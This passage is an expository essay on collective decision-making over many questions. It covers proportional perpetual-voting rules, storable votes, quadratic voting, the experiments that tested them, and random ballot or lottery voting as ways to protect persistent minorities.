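Majority rule can do far worse. Suppose 201 people choose between pizza and curry 100 times. One person always approves only pizza. Each time, a new pair approves only curry, and everyone else approves both. Curry wins every vote by 200 to 199, so the same person loses all 100 votes, though no two people conflict more than once.

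A rule that always puts the worst-off voter first also fails. Someone who has lost once may want only pizza while everyone who has not yet had a conflict wants only curry. The rule then chooses pizza and disappoints all the others at once. By repeating this with new people, Kozachinskiy and colleagues construct a case in which someone loses half the questions.

The bound is not useful for the blocs of 60 and 40. They conflict on all 100 questions, so *C* equals *T* and the bound does not rule out a bloc losing every time.

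### Can voters follow the rules?

Someone who accepts all these guarantees may still prefer majority rule, because voters can check a majority by counting hands. Under a proportional rule, an option with less support can win because of decisions made years earlier. Lackner and Maly (2023), in *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting*, therefore study two classes of rules that are particularly easy to explain. Win-based rules set a voter's weight using only the number of times that voter has won, and loss-based rules use only the number of times the voter has lost.

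The 2021 paper *Perpetual Voting* proves that no win-based or loss-based rule meets more than one of Lackner's three conditions: a limit on dry spells, no effect from unanimous decisions, and proportional shares for fixed blocs. None limits dry spells, because a count of wins or losses does not show when they happened. The paper also proves that Perpetual PAV is the only win-based rule that always gives a fixed bloc at least its proportional share, rounded down. *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting* shows that no win-based rule meets the corresponding standards when preferences can change.

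Taking turns is easy to explain and guarantees everyone a win in each cycle. But it uses only one person's ballot each time, so it may choose an option that 99 of 100 voters dislike. Lackner and Maly also show that any rule that matches its limit on how long a voter can go without a win must sometimes use only one ballot.

However, a rule that is hard to calculate can still be easy to explain. Equal Shares gives everyone the same budget and lets supporters split the cost of a decision, and some cities already use it to choose public projects. Under Phragmén's rule, a group could publish each voter's load after every decision, and anyone could then check the next decision. PAV is harder to follow because changing one ballot may change decisions throughout the package.

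Even voters who understand the rules may disagree about what counts as proportional. Suppose a bloc of 70 voters and five blocs of six decide ten questions, and each bloc always approves its own option. The bloc of 70 should win seven questions, and the other 30 voters should win three. Phragmén's rule gives the large bloc all ten, because ten wins put a load of only 10/70 on each of its members, while a single win would put a load of 1/6 on each member of a small bloc. Perpetual Consensus gives the large bloc seven wins and three of the small blocs one each.

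Phragmén's rule ensures that a bloc never gets less than its share rounded down, and Perpetual Consensus ensures that it never gets more than its share rounded up. Each can violate the other's guarantee. Lackner and Maly prove that no rule can provide both guarantees once preferences may change, so a group has to choose between protecting large blocs from getting too little and preventing them from getting too much.

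## Letting voters put more votes on what matters to them

A proportional rule is meant to give each bloc its share of wins, but it counts a win on a trivial question as much as a win on a vital one. A bloc that wins 40 questions out of 100 may still lose the five it cares about most. Some economists therefore propose letting voters show how much each question matters to them.

When a group votes on only one question, voters can exaggerate how much they care about it. If the group has several questions to decide, it can give each person a fixed number of votes to divide among the questions. Anyone who puts more votes on one question has fewer left for the others, so voters have a reason to save their votes for the questions that matter most to them.

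### Storable votes

*Storable votes* (Casella 2005) describes a committee that meets regularly to decide yes/no questions. Members get one vote for each meeting, which they may cast or save for later, and the option with the most votes wins. A member who abstains at the first two meetings can cast up to three votes at the third. Casella had the European Union in mind. She thought a country should have more weight when a decision threatens one of its fundamental interests, in exchange for less influence over later decisions.

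In other versions, voters cast one regular vote on every question and start with bonus votes they can add whenever they like. The scheme resembles cumulative voting, in which voters divide several votes among the candidates in one election. Illinois used cumulative voting for its lower house until 1980, according to Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) in *An experimental study of storable votes*.

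*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) gives an example in which 100 citizens decide three questions. The same 55 citizens always want one outcome, and the other 45 always want the opposite. The table shows how much each citizen gains from winning a question. The last column shows the votes if everyone casts one regular vote on each question and one bonus vote on the question they value most.

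| Question | Value to each of the 55 | Value to each of the 45 | Regular votes only | With the bonus vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 55–45 | 110–45 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 55–45 | 55–45 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 55–45 | 55–90 |

With the bonus vote, the 45 win question 3. Total satisfaction falls from 165 to 155, but the total value citizens get from the outcomes rises from 330 to 410, because 55 people lose something worth 1 to them and 45 gain something worth 3. Trading votes would not have helped the 45, since the 55 already win every question under majority rule.

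The 55 could defend question 3 by moving their bonus votes there, but they cannot defend all three questions. The 45 can cast up to 90 votes on any one question, so to be sure of winning all three, the 55 would need 36 bonus votes on each, or 108 in total, and they have only 55.

A longer series makes it even harder for a majority to win everything. Casella and colleagues prove that a minority always has some chance of winning if there are more questions than majority members and everyone has enough bonus votes. Suppose four members of a committee oppose the fifth on all five questions, and each member has 20 bonus votes. If the four spread their 80 bonus votes evenly, they cast 20 votes on each question, 16 bonus and 4 regular. The fifth member can cast 21 votes on one question and win it.

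### Why people cast more votes when they care more

Casella's simplest case has two voters and two questions. On each question, each voter is equally likely to want either option, whatever the other voter wants. The strength of a voter's preference is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each voter gets one vote per question and may save the first vote for the second question. Voters don't know how strongly they will feel about the second question until it arrives.

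If both voters cast the same number of votes, each has a 3/4 chance of getting their way, since they agree half the time and a coin toss settles the rest. A voter who casts more votes always wins, and one who casts fewer wins only when the two agree, which is half the time. Casting the first vote immediately therefore raises a voter's chance on the first question by 1/4 and lowers it on the second by 1/4, whatever the other voter does. The average strength of preference on the second question is 1/2, so a voter gains by casting the first vote immediately only if their strength of preference on the first question is more than 1/2.

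On the first question, a voter with a strong preference then wins 7/8 of the time and a voter with a weak preference wins 5/8 of the time. If a win is worth the strength of the preference, the expected value of the first question rises from 0.375 under ordinary voting to about 0.406. The expected value of the second question stays at 0.375, so the total rises by about 4%. Any threshold between 0 and 1 leaves both voters better off if both use it, so they do not need to find the best one.

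The link between strength of preference and votes holds for any number of voters and questions. An additional vote never lowers the chance of winning today's question, so it is worth more when that question matters more. Casting it now gives up the influence it would have had later, which does not depend on how much today's question matters. So if a voter does best by casting three votes on a question, they would not do better by casting fewer on a more important one in the same situation.

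Casella proves that storable votes raise expected welfare with two voters, but she finds counterexamples with more than two. Her analysis suggests that storable votes should still raise welfare if the group is large enough, preferences are not too polarized or the series of decisions is long enough.

### When the result is the same as under majority rule

Storable votes make no difference if the majority has enough votes to outvote the minority on every question. Suppose two blocs with fixed membership decide two questions, and each voter has one regular vote on each question plus two bonus votes. If the majority spreads its bonus votes evenly, it casts two votes per member on each question, while the minority can cast at most three per member on one of them. A majority more than one and a half times the size of the minority can therefore win both. For example, a bloc of 61 can cast 122 votes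 on each question, while the other 39 voters can cast at most 117 on either one.

Voters may also settle into spreading their votes evenly. For example, three people might decide two questions, each with one regular vote per question and two bonus votes. If two of them always cast two votes per question, the third gains nothing by doing anything else. When the other two agree, they cast four votes together and win, because the third can cast at most three. When they disagree, their votes cancel out, and the third can decide the question with a single vote.

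Differences in strength of feeling matter more in large electorates. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes a case in which the two sides differ in size but feel equally strongly on average. In theory, all voters then put their bonus vote on the contest they expect to be closest, and the minority never wins.

This is a serious limitation for anyone who thinks a persistent minority should win some questions regardless of how strongly it cares about them. Suppose all 100 citizens in the earlier example value questions 1, 2 and 3 at 3, 2 and 1. If everyone puts the bonus vote on question 1, the majority of 55 wins it by 110 to 90 and the other two by 55 to 45, as it would win all three under majority rule.

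Supporters of storable votes can reply that the majority should win in this case, because each of the 55 gains as much as each of the 45 loses. The 45 can also win question 2 by 90 votes to 55 if they agree to put their bonus votes there while the majority's are on question 1. But this requires them to coordinate and to guess what the majority will do, so it is much weaker than a guarantee of proportional shares.

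A budget of votes also shows only which questions matter most to a person, not whether that person has more at stake than others. If the 45 cared ten times as much as the 55 about all three questions, they would still have the same number of votes. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman accept this limit. In their model, they define strength by comparing questions for the same voter, and they assume that both groups' preferences follow the same distribution.

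### Linking many decisions

Storable votes do not always pick the option with the higher total value. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein 2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2007) shows that a group can get as close as it likes to always picking that option if it decides enough similar questions.

In their voting example, two people choose between *a* and *b*. Each person has one of four equally likely preferences, favouring either option with a strength of 1 or 2. They want to choose the option with the higher total strength and toss a coin if the totals are equal. With only one question, this rule fails because a person with a mild preference gains by claiming a strong one. If the rule must treat both people and both options equally, the best they can do is vote and toss a coin whenever they disagree.

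Now suppose they face two such questions, and each must report a strong preference on one and a mild preference on the other. Someone who has one of each can report honestly. Someone with two strong preferences has to understate one, and someone with two mild preferences has to overstate one. In this case, the rule is the same as giving each person three votes and requiring them to cast at least one on each question.

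*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions (Extended Version)*, a longer draft from 2004, calculates how much this helps. Mistakes are possible only when the two people disagree and one cares more than the other. In those cases, a coin toss picks the wrong option half the time. Under the linked rule, each person's report on that question is correct with probability 3/4, so both reports are correct 9/16 of the time and both are wrong 1/16 of the time. In the remaining 6/16, the reports are equally strong, so a coin toss decides and is wrong half the time. The chance of a mistake is 1/16 + 3/16, or 1/4.

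With 100 questions, each person would have to report each of the four possible preferences exactly 25 times. If the other person reports honestly, a person gets their way 7/8 of the time with a strong report and 5/8 of the time with a mild one. Someone with one question worth 2 and another worth 1 can then expect 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 19/8 from honest reports, but only 2 × 5/8 + 1 × 7/8 = 17/8 from swapping them. Overstating the less important question loses more on the other one than it gains.

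A person may happen to strongly prefer *b* on 28 questions rather than 25, and so must misreport a few. But the share of questions they must misreport shrinks as the series grows.

The theorem extends this to any finite number of people and options. The group chooses a target rule, which says what it would decide if it knew everyone's preferences. The target must be Pareto efficient in advance, meaning that no other rule would raise one person's expected utility without lowering another's. Each person must report each possible preference as often as its probability implies, and the group applies the target rule to the reports. As the number of questions grows, there is an equilibrium in which people report as truthfully as their quotas allow, and the decisions match the target with probability approaching 1. Jackson and Sonnenschein also show that a person who reports this way gets close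 to the target utility whatever the others do, and that coalitions gain almost nothing by coordinating false reports. They adjust the mechanism slightly for larger groups.

*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects the original paper's definition of approximately truthful reports. The original required as few false statements as possible, which is too strict. Suppose someone must report strengths of 1, 2 and 3 once each, but their true strengths on three questions are 1, 1 and 2. Reporting 1, 3 and 2 takes one false statement. Reporting 1, 2 and 3 takes two, but this person would prefer it because it gives the highest number to the question they care about most. The theorem still holds with a looser limit on false statements, because their share shrinks towards zero as the number of questions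 grows.

The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet in practice. The questions must be independent copies of one another, so a person's preference on one question doesn't help predict their preference on the next. Different people's preferences must also be independent, and the value of a package must be the sum of the values of its outcomes. The group must also know how likely each person is to have each preference, since the quotas depend on it. If the group sets a quota of 50 strong reports in 100 questions, someone who cares strongly about 75 must report 25 of those preferences as mild, and someone who cares strongly about 25 must report 25 mild preferences as strong.

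Storable votes do not have this problem, because the group can choose the number of bonus votes without knowing anyone's preferences. But storable votes usually fall short of the best possible result, by an amount that depends on those preferences.

### Quadratic voting

In a large electorate, a voter with several bonus votes usually does best to put them all on one question. The votes then show which question matters most to that person but not by how much. Quadratic voting discourages this by giving each voter a budget of credits and requiring more of them for each additional vote on the same question. Casting *x* votes takes *x*² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9.

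Suppose each of the 100 citizens in the earlier example has 14 credits, exactly enough to cast three votes on the question that matters most to them, two on the next and one on the last, since 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The 55 win question 1 by 165 to 45 and question 2 by 110 to 90, and the 45 win question 3 by 135 to 55. The number of votes on each side equals the total value that side attaches to winning.

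Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, explain why voters would divide their credits in this way. If a vote is equally likely to change the result on every question, the benefit of casting another vote on a question is proportional to how much the voter values that question. The credits needed for another vote are roughly proportional to the number of votes the voter has already cast on it. Voters therefore do best by casting votes in proportion to value. But a vote is more likely to change the result in a close contest than in a landslide, so the argument holds only if voters ignore such differences or don't notice them.

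### Laboratory experiments

Storable votes may be too difficult for ordinary voters. To vote optimally, a person must compare the chance that one more vote changes today's result with the chance that it changes a later one, and both chances depend on how everyone else votes. Whoever sets the order of the questions can make this comparison harder.

In the 2006 study, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey tested how well people use bonus votes. In their experiment, 182 students at Caltech and UCLA voted in groups of two, three or six on two or three questions in a row. Each student had one regular vote per question and as many bonus votes as there were questions. A computer gave each student a random value between −100 and 100 for each question. A negative value meant the student opposed the proposal. Whenever a vote went their way, students earned money in proportion to the size of their value. Most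 sessions repeated the series 30 times with new groups.

The researchers scored the results on a scale where 0 is the result of tossing a coin whenever a group disagrees and 100 is the result of always choosing the side with the higher total value. Compared with ordinary votes, storable votes raised the average score by 38 points in groups of two and by 4 in groups of six, but lowered it by 3 in groups of three.

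The gain was largest in groups of two because ordinary voting does no better than a coin toss when two people disagree. In groups of three, majority rule already does well, and storable votes can give one person too much power over the last question. If two voters spend their bonus votes on the first of two questions and the third saves hers, she has three votes against their two on the last question and wins it even if she hardly cares about it.

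Students' earnings closely matched the theory, but their voting did not. In groups of two with two questions, the theoretical strategy is to cast one vote on the first question if its value is below 50 and all three if it is higher. Many students cast two votes at middling values, but nearly all of them cast more votes when the value was higher. In every session with two questions, more than half of the students broke this pattern in fewer than 10% of their decisions. These results are good evidence that voters can benefit from the scheme without solving the game, at least in small groups with short series.

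*Minorities and Storable Votes* reports a harder test, in which 167 students formed committees with permanent minorities, whose members always wanted the opposite of what the majority wanted. Each committee decided two questions, and each member had two bonus votes. In some sessions, members of a group had independent values, and in others they all had the same value. The table shows how often the minority won and how much its members earned compared with members of the majority.

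| Majority and minority | Values within a group | Predicted minority wins | Actual minority wins | Minority earnings as a share of majority earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2 | Independent | 19% | About 15% | 16–20% |
| 5 against 4 | Independent | 25% | About 23% | 30% |
| 3 against 2 | The same | 25% | 20–25% | 33–45% |

Under majority rule, the minority would have lost every vote and earned nothing, so it gained from storable votes. When members of each group shared the same values, storable votes also raised the committees' total score by an average of 2 points on a scale from random decisions to the best possible ones, less than the predicted 7. When values were independent, the total score fell by almost 10 points, more than the predicted 4.

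The researchers expected majorities to have trouble coordinating, so in some sessions one student voted for the whole group, and in others members could exchange messages before voting. Neither change made the results more efficient.

### Real voters and their own priorities

In these experiments, the researchers chose how much each student cared about each question. Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues instead surveyed students who had just voted in Columbia University's 2006 student elections. The students scored the importance of each two-way contest from 1 to 10 and said where they would have cast one bonus vote. Casella and colleagues used 276 responses from the School of General Studies, which had three such contests, and 502 from Columbia College, which had four.

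Most students would have used the bonus vote as the theory assumes. In General Studies, 89% chose a contest they had scored highest, as did 81% in Columbia College. Few seemed to look for the closest contest, and many could not have identified it. Almost half of the General Studies students who predicted the winner of the presidential contest were wrong.

The bonus votes would not have changed any result in either sample. To estimate how often they might, the researchers simulated 10,000 electorates for each school by repeatedly drawing students at random from the sample. They tried four assumptions about how voters would use the bonus vote. The minority won at least one contest in 14–16% of the General Studies simulations and 11–29% of the Columbia College simulations. When it did, total welfare, measured by the students' scores, rose in 86–96% of cases in Columbia College, but in at most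 72% in General Studies, where the two sides felt about equally strongly.

The Columbia College result depends heavily on one contest, for academic affairs representative. In the sample, the winner led by only 230 votes to 195, and the loser's supporters scored the contest higher on average, 6.1 compared with 4.9. But in the actual election the winner led by 1,060 to 634, and bonus votes cast at the same rate as in the sample could not have overturned that lead. The simulations therefore show what storable votes can do in a close contest where the minority feels more strongly, but they are much weaker evidence of how often such contests occur.

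Casella and Sanchez compared storable votes with quadratic voting on political questions. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them about four initiatives that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot. The initiatives concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Only the first and last reached the ballot. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the initiatives according to how important each was to them.

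Half of the participants then received one bonus vote. The other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2 each, two with a weight of 1.5 each or a single vote with a weight of 2. Voting on fewer initiatives gave each vote more weight but lowered the total weight. To give people a reason to choose carefully, the researchers promised $250 to an organization supporting any initiative that passed under the new rules.

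Both schemes gave the same four results as majority rule. In the storable-votes group, the immigration initiative lost by 129 votes to 125 before bonus votes were counted. The bonus votes widened the margin to 181–170 because more of them went to the opponents, even though the supporters had assigned the initiative more points in total and should have benefited.

Casella and Sanchez also simulated 10,000 electorates from each group. To compare the schemes on the same preferences, they then combined the groups and modelled how participants would vote under each scheme. The table shows the average scores, where 0 means deciding at random and 100 means always choosing the side with more points.

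| Scheme | Simulations with at least one minority win | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | | 89 |
| Storable votes | 18% | 94 |
| Quadratic voting | 34% | 97 |

The differences in average score were not statistically significant. Total points fell in 13–14% of the simulations with a minority win. When the researchers used participants' actual choices in the separate groups, the share was 28% for storable votes and 36% for quadratic voting.

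Participants also concentrated their votes too much. Under quadratic voting, 40% chose the single heavy vote, although theory recommended it for only 24%, given the points they had assigned. Quadratic voting performed better in further simulations that added a regular vote on each initiative, which made it more like storable votes.

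## Deciding by lottery

Storable votes help a persistent minority most when its members care about some questions more than their opponents do. Random ballot gives the minority a chance of winning on each question, however much its members care about it. Everyone votes, someone draws one ballot at random, and the option on that ballot wins. If 60 people vote yes and 40 vote no, yes wins with probability 60% and no with probability 40%. The group keeps no record of past decisions, and nobody has to save votes for later questions.

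Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, suggested electing legislators by drawing one ballot at random in each district. A 40% minority scattered across a state can lose every district under majority rule. Under lottery voting it would win 40% of the seats on average wherever its members lived, and redrawing the boundaries would not change that. A party with 5% of the vote in each of 100 districts would win between two and eight seats about 90% of the time, and would have less than a 0.6% chance of winning none.

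Amar wanted the legislature to keep deciding bills by majority vote. Saunders (2010) argues in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* that groups could also use lottery voting to decide questions directly. The arithmetic is the same for 100 questions as for 100 seats.

### An equal chance of deciding

Saunders distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse. Democracy requires decisions to respond to what members of the group say they want. Political equality requires that members have equal influence, or an equal chance of influence. Majority rule requires that the option with the most votes win. Random ballot meets the first two requirements but not the third, so a defense of majority rule needs an argument beyond democracy and political equality.

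With 100 voters, random ballot gives each a 1% chance of deciding the question, and Amar points out that this chance doesn't depend on how anyone else votes. Under majority rule, nobody's vote is decisive when the tally is 60 to 40. By Ingham and Kolodny's measure, every voter has the same power under random ballot, because switching sides changes the probability of a yes by one percentage point.

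Under random ballot, voters in larger groups are more likely to get their way, and Saunders thinks they should be. He adapts an example in which three-quarters of a society care only about economic efficiency and a quarter care about beauty and the environment. If they face four decisions in which these concerns conflict, it seems unfair for the larger group to win all four. It also seems unfair to toss a coin each time, which would give the smaller group two wins on average. Random ballot would give it one on average, in proportion to its size.

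May's theorem covers only rules without an element of chance, so it does not count against random ballot. Saunders argues that random ballot still has the features that make May's conditions attractive. Swapping two voters' ballots leaves the probabilities unchanged, reversing every vote swaps the two options' probabilities, and each extra vote for an option makes it more likely to win.

### Why sincere voting is safe

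A voter's ballot affects the result only if it is drawn from the hat, in which case the voter gets whatever is on it. So voting for one's favourite is always best, and a supporter of a small party never has a reason to vote for a larger party they like less.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked which schemes are strategyproof among all those that turn voters' rankings into a probability for each option. He assumed that voters judge the results by expected utility. Random ballot is strategyproof. So is drawing two options from a hat and holding a majority vote between them, and so is tossing a coin to choose between those two schemes.

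Gibbard proved that every strategyproof scheme is a lottery over simpler schemes, in each of which either one person's ballot decides the outcome or only two fixed options can win. An important step in the proof is that when a voter swaps two neighbouring options, *x* and *y*, on the ballot, a strategyproof scheme can only move probability between *x* and *y*. If the swap also made a better option more likely, a voter who was nearly indifferent between *x* and *y* would swap them dishonestly. This restriction rules out nearly every way of combining the ballots.

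When there are three options, the scheme that draws two of them has a one-in-three chance of leaving out an option that everybody ranks first. Gibbard showed that if a scheme must never choose an option that everyone ranks below some other option, and there are at least three options, only lotteries over dictators remain. Random ballot is the lottery that gives every voter the same chance of being the dictator.

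Drawing two options has an advantage over random ballot. A Condorcet winner wins whenever it is drawn, which happens two-thirds of the time when there are three options. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) proves that no strategyproof scheme can guarantee a Condorcet winner a higher probability of winning, and that schemes closer to random ballot are better at avoiding options that everyone ranks below some other option.

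Gibbard called his examples unattractive and concluded that any strategyproof scheme is "grossly defective" in other ways. His theorem gives no reason to prefer random ballot to majority rule on yes/no questions, because both are strategyproof there. On those questions, the case for random ballot depends on how the minority fares over the whole series.

### Before the draw and after it

Random ballot is fair before the draw, because each side's chance of winning matches its share of the voters. It is fair after the draw only if each side's share of the actual wins also matches its share of the voters. That does not happen on a single question, where one side gets everything and the other gets nothing, just as under majority rule.

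Repetition brings a bloc's share of the wins closer to its share of the votes. Suppose the same blocs of 60 and 40 vote against each other on each of *T* questions. The 40 expect to win 0.4*T* of them, with a standard deviation of √(*T* × 0.4 × 0.6). The last column of the table gives the corresponding risk for a smaller minority.

| Questions | Wins the 40 expect | Standard deviation | Chance that the 40 win nothing | Chance that a minority of 5 wins nothing |
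|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 100 | 40 | 4.9 | practically zero | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 15.5 | practically zero | practically zero |

The standard deviation of the number of questions a group wins grows more slowly than the number of questions decided. As a share of all questions, it falls from about 15 percentage points after ten questions to 1.5 after a thousand. The smaller a minority is, the longer the series it needs to be reasonably sure of winning anything.

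Luck still matters after 100 questions. The 40 win between 30 and 50 questions about 97% of the time, but they win at least half almost 3% of the time. A rule that satisfies PJR would give them exactly 40, which the lottery does only about 8% of the time.

Saunders accepts that under random ballot, groups give up their claim to proportional outcomes in return for proportional chances, and he thinks the fairness lies in the procedure. A minority that has lost every vote so far still has a real chance of winning the next one. Random ballot therefore answers the complaint that a persistent minority has no influence. It is less effective against the complaint that the minority's preferences go unsatisfied, since an unlucky group may keep losing for a long time.

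### Drawing lots or taking turns

A group can remove the luck by having its members take turns deciding in a fixed order, as under serial dictatorship. The 40 then win exactly 40 questions in every complete cycle, and *Online Temporal Voting* shows that such a rule is also strategyproof.

Saunders thinks turn-taking would be impractical because it is unclear how groups could take turns if their membership kept changing, and because each group would try to have important decisions come up on its turn. Having individuals take turns instead of groups removes the first difficulty but not the second. If everyone knows that Dana will decide the seventh question, whoever sets the agenda can save a sensitive proposal for her or make sure she never sees it, and nobody has any reason to discuss the proposal with the other 99. With random ballot, the draw comes after the vote, so nobody knows in advance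 whom to wait for or lobby.

A compromise is to draw names at random without putting them back until everyone has had a turn. The 40 then win exactly 40 questions in each cycle. After 50 questions, the standard deviation of their wins is about 2.5, compared with 3.5 under random ballot. Sincere voting is still safe, because a person's vote doesn't affect when their name is drawn. But towards the end of a cycle people can work out who is left, and by the last question everyone knows who will decide it.

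### A compromise that random ballot misses

Suppose a town is choosing a site for its library. Of 100 voters, 60 live in the north and 40 in the south.

| Site | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 1 |
| Centre | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Random ballot gives each northerner an expected value of 0.6 and each southerner 0.4. Everyone would be better off with the central site, which is worth 0.8 to each of them, but it can never win under random ballot because nobody ranks it first. It also loses under majority rule, because the 60 northerners prefer the northern site.

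Random ballot never picks a site that everyone likes less than some other site. But the 60 like the north best and the 40 like the south best, and everyone prefers the centre to the lottery between the two. Gibbard proved more generally that, with three or more options, any strategyproof scheme that never leaves voters with a lottery they would all exchange for another must be the dictatorship of one fixed person.

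Approval ballots can lead to the compromise if people are indifferent between the options they mark. If the 60 mark north and centre and the 40 mark south and centre, the group can draw one ballot after another, each time keeping only the options that voter approves, unless that would leave none. Once both kinds of ballot have been drawn, the central site wins. But if northerners prefer their own site, each of them does better by marking it alone, and the compromise disappears. Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, proves that once ballots may contain ties, no extension of random ballot is both strategyproof and efficient. A lottery is efficient if no other lottery would make some people better off and nobody worse off.

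### Mixing options by the Nash product

Other researchers look for a fair lottery without requiring that sincere voting always be safe. Chandak and colleagues list several papers on this problem, including Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005) and Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2020). In this work, a voter's satisfaction is the probability that an option they approve wins. A basic fair-share condition requires this probability to be at least 1/*n* for each of the *n* voters. Stronger conditions give groups a share in proportion to their size.

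The Nash product rule chooses the lottery that maximizes the product of all the voters' probabilities of getting a site they approve. If the 60 approve only the northern site and the 40 only the southern one, and the north gets probability *p*, the product is *p*⁶⁰ × (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. It is largest when *p* is 0.6, the same as under random ballot. But if everyone also approves the centre, the rule chooses it for certain, because that gives every voter a probability of 1.

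The rule's guarantee for groups has a short proof. Let *u*(*i*) be voter *i*'s probability under the chosen lottery. Suppose a tiny amount of probability moves to some option *x* from all the options, in proportion to their current probabilities. The logarithm of the product of all the *u*(*i*) then changes in proportion to the sum of 1/*u*(*i*) over the supporters of *x*, minus *n*. The lottery maximizes the product, so this change cannot be positive, and the sum is at most *n*. For a single voter, *u*(*i*) is therefore at least 1/*n*. If 40 of 100 voters all approve *x*, their average 1/*u*(*i*) is at most 100/40, so their average *u*(*i*) is at least 40%.

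If the same question keeps coming up, the group can treat each option's probability as its share of the decisions and does not need to draw lots.

Voters can manipulate the rule by not marking a site they would accept. If one northerner marks only the northern site while everyone else also marks the centre, the north gets a probability of 1/41 and the centre 40/41, which raises that voter's expected value from 0.8 to about 0.805. If 59 of the 60 northerners do this, the north gets about 60% and their expected value rises to 0.92. This gives the southerners a reason to mark only the southern site. If everyone marks only their favourite, the result is again the 60–40 lottery, which every voter likes less than the centre.

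### The lottery as a threat

Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino have studied schemes that get voters to compromise by making an unattractive lottery the alternative. In a simple version, each voter names a favourite and a compromise. If everyone names the same compromise, it wins. Otherwise, the favourite on a randomly drawn ballot wins.

In the library example, suppose everyone expects the others to name the centre. A northerner who also names it gets 0.8, while one who refuses triggers the lottery and expects 0.6. A southerner who refuses expects 0.4 instead of 0.8. So nobody gains by refusing, and the group reaches the compromise even though each person is free to reject it. Majority rule gives the southerners no such bargaining power, since the 60 northerners can choose the northern site without their agreement.

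The threat works only when everyone values the compromise more than the lottery. If 85 people lived in the north, each of them would expect 0.85 from the lottery and would refuse the centre. The scheme also lets one person with unusual tastes block a compromise that suits the other 99. Requiring only 95% support would remove this veto, but then a few people could refuse without risking the compromise, so the threat would no longer deter them.

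### One draw on a grave question

Averaging over a long series of lotteries protects minorities, but it doesn't prevent a single decision from doing great damage, and repetition makes such a decision more likely. Suppose one voter in a hundred supports a disastrous option on each of 100 questions. Each draw has only a 1% chance of choosing it, but the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Amar makes a similar point about offices. If 2% of people vote for eccentrics, one eccentric in an assembly of fifty does little harm, but an eccentric governor could paralyse the state.

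Saunders gives several replies. Courts can strike down decisions that violate rights, as they do under majority rule. Some people now vote for extremists only as a protest, and might stop if their ballots could decide the outcome. A group could also ignore any option with less than, say, 10% support. With such a threshold, however, sincere voting would no longer be safe, because a voter whose favourite has 5% support would waste a ballot by naming it.

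Under random ballot, an option that 99 of 100 voters rank first has a 99% chance of winning, and it is hard to bring this much closer to certainty without a threshold. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) proves that if voters are nearly indifferent between their two best options, no strategyproof scheme that avoids unanimously worse options can guarantee noticeably more than random ballot does. This holds even if the scheme only has to be strategyproof for such voters.

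Given these replies, random ballot is best suited to minor questions. Saunders himself recommends it for conflicts of interest in which no option is terrible, such as friends choosing a restaurant. He also accepts that experts or small deliberative bodies may be better at deciding questions where important rights are at stake.

Amar rejects lottery voting on bills for a different reason, which is that the losers could bring the proposal back the next day. If a 60–40 legislature voted on the same bill every month, the law would change in 48% of months on average. A ban on reconsideration would be hard to enforce, because someone would have to judge how much an amended bill differs from the old one, and circumstances sometimes change. Saunders suggests protecting each decision for a fixed period, set by a separate vote held at the same time. Voters would choose the period before they knew who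 had won, so they would have to weigh the risk of being stuck with a bad policy against the benefit of protecting a good one. Lotteries may also give different sides control of related decisions, which is especially worrying on matters of principle.

### Who answers for the result

A majority can defend its decision, and voters can punish a government that decides badly. When a draw settles the question, the person responsible may be an anonymous voter who never has to explain the choice. Random ballot may also weaken discussion, since a group can refuse to argue and leave the decision to chance.

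Saunders answers that random ballot gives everyone more reason to persuade others. Under majority rule, a secure majority can ignore the minority, and a minority that grows from 10% to 20% gains nothing. Under random ballot, that growth doubles the minority's chance of winning, and the larger group can lose any vote that isn't unanimous. He also suggests public voting, so that people who press unreasonable demands have to do so openly.

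Amar makes the same argument about politicians. He imagines an incumbent with 60% support who could try to win over another 30% of the voters. The attempt has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of losing half the incumbent's supporters. Under majority rule, a cautious incumbent does nothing, because 60% is enough to win. Under lottery voting, the attempt raises the chance of re-election from 60% to 84%.

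People must also trust the draw. *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) replaces it with a number game. For example, each of 100 voters could write down a number from 0 to 99 with their vote, and the last two digits of the sum of the numbers would pick the winning ballot. If at least two voters choose their numbers at random, nobody can steer the result by changing a number. The procedure isn't strategyproof, because someone who guessed all the other numbers could choose one that makes an ally's ballot win, but a voter still gains nothing by naming a false favourite.

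### Fewer wins in total

Random ballot sometimes satisfies 40 people when it could have satisfied 60. In the example with fixed blocs, each of the 60 expects 60 wins and each of the 40 expects 40, so total satisfaction averages 5,200, compared with 6,000 under majority rule. If the minority is a share *q* of the voters, random ballot lowers the share of voters satisfied on each question by an average of *q*(1 − 2*q*). This loss is largest, at 12.5% of voters, when the vote splits 75 to 25, and small when the vote is nearly tied or nearly unanimous.

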